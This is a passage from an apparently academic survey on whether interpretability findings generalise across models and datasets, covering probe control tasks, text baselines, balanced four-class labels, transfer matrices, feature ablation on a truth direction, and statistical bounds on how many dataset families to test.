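Bai and colleagues' test leaves open what it means for two models to share a mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects in which they might correspond:

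| Respect | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | a component that does the same job |
| Positional | its layer, or its relative depth |
| Developmental | when it appears during training |
| Relational | how it interacts with other components |
| Configurational | its region or shape in the space of weights or activations |

A claim can hold in some respects but not in others. Trott, for example, studied attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each size that started from different random weights.

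In all four model sizes, heads that attend to the previous token tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token. The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they appeared in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

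These are very simple heads in closely related models trained on the same data, and Trott chose them as an easy case. He also measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect predictions, so the study does not establish the functional correspondence he regards as the minimum.

Sadeghi and Becker point out that whether two models agree on a concept may depend on whether a researcher is reading it or changing it, and they use different rules to transfer probes and steering directions between models. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found a direction that controlled cognitive biases, such as neglect of base rates, in an instruction-tuned model. The same procedure worked poorly on a closely related model trained to reason at length. They used a fixed steering strength, which may explain part of the failure.

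Trott's five respects all concern changes to the model (M in Lee and colleagues' inequality), while the tests on 113 and 40 datasets changed the data (D). Trott mentions prompts as another source of variation but does not include them in his framework. A mechanism could therefore appear in every Pythia model on ordinary stories and still work differently on computer code.

### Can the success rates be combined?

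| Study | Unit | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | dataset | a sparse-autoencoder probe beats ordinary probes | 2.2% to 19.6%, depending on the probes |
| *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | input | steering does not move the answer the wrong way | 50% to 97%, depending on the dataset |
| Bai and colleagues | project | no reproducibility failure | under 10% |
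| Bai and colleagues | project | no coherence failure | 20% |

These rates count different things, so their average would have no clear meaning. The first row compares methods with each other, so a sparse-autoencoder probe with an AUROC of 0.95 counts as a failure if logistic regression reaches 0.96, even though both clearly detect the concept. In the second row, a method that moved answers at random would succeed half the time. In the last two rows, a missing software package can count against a project whose conclusion is correct.

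The samples are not comparable either. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately included datasets they expected to be difficult, most of Tan and colleagues' questions came from a single collection, and AI agents produced two-thirds of Bai and colleagues' projects. To estimate a replication rate for interpretability, researchers would have to draw a random sample of published claims and test each on new data against a standard set in advance.

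## How can a claim be tested beyond the dataset it came from?

A high probe score has several possible explanations besides the one a researcher hopes for. The easiest tests need only the original dataset, while later ones need new labels, new datasets or changes to the model's activations.

### Can the probe learn arbitrary labels?

A flexible probe may use the activations only to recognise words and then memorise the right label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, every "cat" in the training and test data counted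 as an adverb. A language model has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. The test measures

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are the results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
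| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it is far better at memorising, so the gain is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

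Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves a lot of it. They treat probing as a way to estimate how much information activations carry about a label, and argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find because it gives the best estimate. But the activations cannot carry more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the interesting question is how easily the information can be extracted, which they leave open. Whether a linear probe can extract it is one form of that question, so the objection has less force against linear probes.

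In practice the disagreement may matter little, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' control largely agree on which probes to prefer. One exception is in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a probe based on prompting reached 74% on random tags. That result would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

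Control tasks are still a standard recommendation, for instance in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but some researchers now use a much weaker version. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels of individual examples and reports an accuracy of 0.332 on a three-class task, which is about chance. This result was almost certain, because shuffling leaves no pattern that holds in both the training and the test examples. Even a probe with a huge capacity to memorise should score at chance on new examples. The check can expose a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise, which is what Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure.

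A better control keeps the structure that a probe might exploit. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the control's labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

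High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds. If every true statement in a dataset is longer than the false ones, a probe for length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. High selectivity also doesn't show that the concept accounts for much of the activation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* proposes reverse predictivity to measure this.

### What can a detector score without the concept?

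Probes can also be compared with detectors that have no access to the concept, such as the classifiers that predicted SNLI's labels from the hypothesis alone. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for probes that judge whether a case violates a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. On four of seven public benchmarks, a classifier that only counted words, without seeing the rule, did so well that the benchmark could not show whether a detector used the rule.

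On the main benchmark, a difference-of-means probe had an average AUROC of 0.952 over 20 domains. A word counter had 0.896, and a sentiment direction learned from the film reviews in SST-2 had 0.914, presumably because descriptions of violations contain more negative language. A researcher who tested the SST-2 direction only on this benchmark could mistake it for a detector of illegal conduct.

Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their probe would pass if it significantly beat the best baseline in at least 12 domains. It did so in 11. An earlier calculation had given 13 because a faulty filter dropped the sentiment baseline and a rounding error caused one domain to be wrongly counted as a success.

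Rewriting the test questions is another way to remove verbal cues. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences. Two classifiers based on word statistics scored 100% on the original questions but 50.0% and 43.8% on rewritten ones. On the rewritten questions, the probe scored 59.4% and a simple list of keywords scored 75.0%. All four of these lower scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a small test set. With 32 questions, random guessing would score at least 59.4% about one time in five.

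A researcher who knows the confound can subtract it from the activations, but this may also remove the concept, as happened with the types of reasoning that Sahoo and colleagues studied. It is safer to build a dataset in which the confound doesn't predict the label.

### Labels that no single cue predicts

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, did this for answers that a model gives to trivia questions. Correct answers may differ from wrong ones in length or phrasing, and a probe trained to separate them can learn that difference. Bhandari and colleagues therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right:

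| Model's answer | Added word | Target |
|---|---|---|
| correct | True | 1 |
| correct | False | 0 |
| wrong | True | 0 |
| wrong | False | 1 |

The four classes are equally common in training. Half the correct answers and half the wrong ones have target 1, so no property of the answer alone predicts the target better than chance. The added word alone doesn't either, because "True" and "False" each have target 1 half the time. A probe has to use both the answer and the added word to do better than chance.

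The target depends on whether correctness and the added word match, the same structure as the colour of an Othello disc. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already compared the two, but a non-linear probe can do the comparison itself. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A non-linear probe that predicts 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False", and 0 otherwise, is right 70% of the time without any information about correctness beyond length. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their non-linear probes might work this way.

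They trained the probes on 20,000 questions from TriviaQA and tested them without retraining on two other sets of questions, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA asks about obscure people and things. The table gives AUROCs for small neural networks and for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which corrects difference of means for other variation, as Marks and Tegmark's probe does:

| Model | Test set | Four classes, non-linear | Four classes, LDA | Correct or wrong, non-linear |
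|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

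The four-class probes transferred better than probes with ordinary labels in every case except Qwen on PopQA, or five of six. In Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better than the four-class probes on TriviaQA and worse on the other datasets, as expected if they had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. In Qwen, the ordinary probe was already worse on TriviaQA, so its lower score on HaluEval is not evidence that it learned such cues.

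The two kinds of probe differ in more than their labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. The four-class probes read the activation at the added word, and the ordinary probes read it at the end of the answer. Training ordinary probes at the added word would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of position. The test answers also differed. A four-class test set contains every answer twice, so if both sets used the same answers, it would be twice the size of the ordinary one. For Gemma on HaluEval, the four-class set has 1,712 examples and the ordinary one has 2,572.

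Non-linear probes beat the best linear ones by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on TriviaQA and led in five of six transfers to other datasets. Qwen on PopQA was again the exception, with the difference-of-means probe scoring 0.67, well above the neural network. The difference-of-means probe also scored 0.67 on HaluEval but only 0.54 on TriviaQA's validation data, so a researcher who chose probes by their TriviaQA scores would have discarded it. A neural network can multiply two linear features, so its advantage isn't clear evidence that models represent correctness non-linearly.

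PopQA's labels may also explain part of the weak transfer. Many responses were requests to clarify which of several people with the same name the question was about, and the automatic scoring marked these wrong. They made up 15.6% of Qwen's responses on PopQA and 21.7% of Llama's, compared with at most 1.35% on TriviaQA.

Bhandari and colleagues then reduced Gemma's activations to the directions with the largest values on TriviaQA and retrained the non-linear probe:

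| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.68 | not significant |

On TriviaQA, 16 directions preserve most of the signal, but with only those 16 the probe no longer transfers to PopQA. A single useful direction that ranked 200th on TriviaQA would produce a similar drop, because keeping fewer than 200 directions would remove it. The drop therefore does not show that the signal for PopQA needs hundreds of dimensions.

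Sadhu and colleagues used the same balanced design for rules. Each of 200 templates has two rules and two scenarios, and each scenario violates one rule and complies with the other. Their existing probes had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54 on these cases, and the best probe trained on such cases reached 0.67. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.85 on a subset, so the task is solvable. Deleting the rules from the text changed the earlier score of 0.952 by only 0.003, so that score evidently did not depend on the rules.

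### New datasets and new families

Balanced labels remove only the cues that a researcher has thought of. Testing on other datasets can reveal others. A full transfer matrix, like the seven-by-seven one from Azizian and colleagues, has a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Low scores across a row suggest that the probe learned the wrong direction from that training set. Low scores down a column suggest that the test set is hard or has bad labels, especially if a probe trained on the same dataset also does badly. A single transfer score can't distinguish between these explanations.

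*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) relates transfer to geometry. Suppose that a probe learns to separate squares from circles using red shapes, and we test it on blue ones. Let u_red and u_blue be the differences between the two shapes' average activations in each colour, and let α be the cosine similarity of these differences. If the remaining variation is the same in all directions, with standard deviation σ, and we centre the scores on the blue data, the accuracy is

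Φ(α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

With ‖u_blue‖ = 4σ, this is 98% for α = 1, 84% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 0. Centring matters because a probe's threshold may fail on new data even when its direction works. When Sadhu and colleagues kept one threshold across domains, false-positive rates rose to 77–94%.

A matrix can also be misleadingly good. The one in *Rift* is perfect, but all the lies share a prompt template, and the AUROC is at least 0.965 at every layer, which is consistent with a difference in surface wording. High transfer shows that two datasets share something a probe can detect, but the SST-2 direction shows that this need not be the labeled concept.

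Researchers often train a probe on all datasets but one and test it on the one left out. Training on several datasets together generally improves transfer, as it did for truth probes and in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), but the results can vary widely. *Latent Undertow* (2026) ran this test on 29 datasets with probes that detect the intent behind a prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across the held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both the training and test data.

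Part of this spread may come from how the collection was built, since only seven of the 29 datasets contained both classes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a similar collection, in which six of 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe can then learn to recognise the dataset instead of the intent. Testing on a held-out dataset removes that advantage, but a probe that calls every prompt malicious will still score 100% on some held-out datasets and 0% on others.

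Leaving out one dataset is also a weak test if close relatives remain in the training data. Sadhu and colleagues had eleven datasets in two broad families: violations of rules or professional standards, and unsafe content. The second family includes two versions of the same dataset, so a probe tested on one version had trained on the other. Holding out the entire family was much harder:

| Training data | AUROC |
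|---|---|
| the same dataset | 0.849 |
| the ten other datasets | 0.728 |
| only the other family | 0.55 and 0.48 |
| none (random directions, ten others used for selection) | 0.557 |

A word counter trained on the ten other datasets also averaged 0.728. The result in the second row could therefore come largely from shared vocabulary, and a user would learn little about a new family from either method.

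The difficulty of the test depends on how researchers divide the data into families. In Ying and colleagues' data, definitional truth transferred almost perfectly to empirical truth but poorly to sycophantic lying. A researcher who counted each of the five kinds of truth as a family would report much better transfer than one who held out all the lying data. Researchers therefore need to define the families before seeing the results.

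### What the probe reads and what the model uses

Even perfect transfer concerns only what a probe can read. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared this with what affects the model's output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer questions about factual statements deceptively, with "True" or "False", and examined Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction. A sparse autoencoder split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, and w is the truth direction, the probe's score is approximately

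w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways: by the size of w·dᵢ, and by how much a small change in fᵢ would alter the model's preference for "True". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. These are the results for sets of 16 features:

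| Removed from the activations | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features with the largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Features the output is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model uses it. The first row of the table also weakens the contrast in the paper's title. Alignment does not depend on fᵢ, so a feature can rank high even if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing 16 of them had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction. In this case, the information the probe picks up on real text largely drives the model's behaviour, and the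 mismatch comes from inspecting the probe's weights alone.

It is less certain that these features represent truth. In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. This is partly because the model originally answered "True" 710 times, but the removal also changed a larger share of "True" answers (12%) than of "False" ones (4%). Features that only make the model more likely to output the word "True" could have the same effect. The study also covers mainly one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

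A more general weakness of removing a single direction is that the activation may still contain the property elsewhere. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a model that stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first number and a researcher sets that number to zero, the activation becomes (0, y), and a new probe can recover y perfectly. Whether the model's answers change depends on which copy it uses, so neither a large drop in accuracy nor the absence of one shows whether the model needs y.

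When Jiang removed one direction from small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, retrained probes recovered their accuracy in almost every case. Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions. Features that had looked irrelevant when Jiang removed one direction turned out to be essential. But removing many directions may also damage correlated concepts, as Kumar and colleagues warned, and it leaves any non-linear copy of the property intact.

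The results of interventions also depend on the dataset. The sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues learned from templates usually reversed the model's predictions on those templates, but seldom on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A causal claim about a concept in general therefore needs to be tested on the same held-out families of datasets as a claim that a probe can read the concept.

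### How many families are enough?

Suppose a researcher draws n families at random, and a result holds in all of them. If it holds in a share p of all families, the chance of this outcome is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For five families, this gives 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55, so the result could still fail in up to 45% of all families. A single failure lowers the bound considerably in small samples:

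| Families tested | Lower bound if all succeed | Lower bound if all but one succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 17 | 84% | 75% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

The researcher has to define success beforehand, for example as an AUROC at least 0.1 above the best text baseline. The dataset families must also be independent of one another. If Bhandari and colleagues' six transfers were independent random draws, five successes would put a lower bound of 42% on the success rate. But the transfers come from three models and two datasets, so they are much weaker evidence about new datasets. Liu and colleagues held out only three kinds of task. Even if these were a random draw and all three counted as successes, the lower bound would be 37%.

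Familiar datasets are not a random sample. Liu and colleagues took their kinds of task from T0 and Flan, existing collections of tasks that already had labelled data. Researchers prefer facts that models know well, short English texts and labels that people agree on. They may also keep using a dataset because earlier probes worked on it. These habits all make a probe more likely to succeed, and testing more datasets of the same kind doesn't correct for them.

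For example, suppose familiar families make up a tenth of the total, and a result holds in all of them and in 40% of the others. The result then holds in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46% of all families. But a researcher who tests 17 familiar families will see 17 successes and calculate a lower bound of 84% on that share.

To draw at random, a researcher needs a list to draw from. For factual relations, the list could be all the relations in a large database, and the researcher would build the dataset for each selected relation before anyone trains a probe. The bound would then apply to relations in that database. No comparable list exists for truth or deception, so somebody would have to decide what to include in one.
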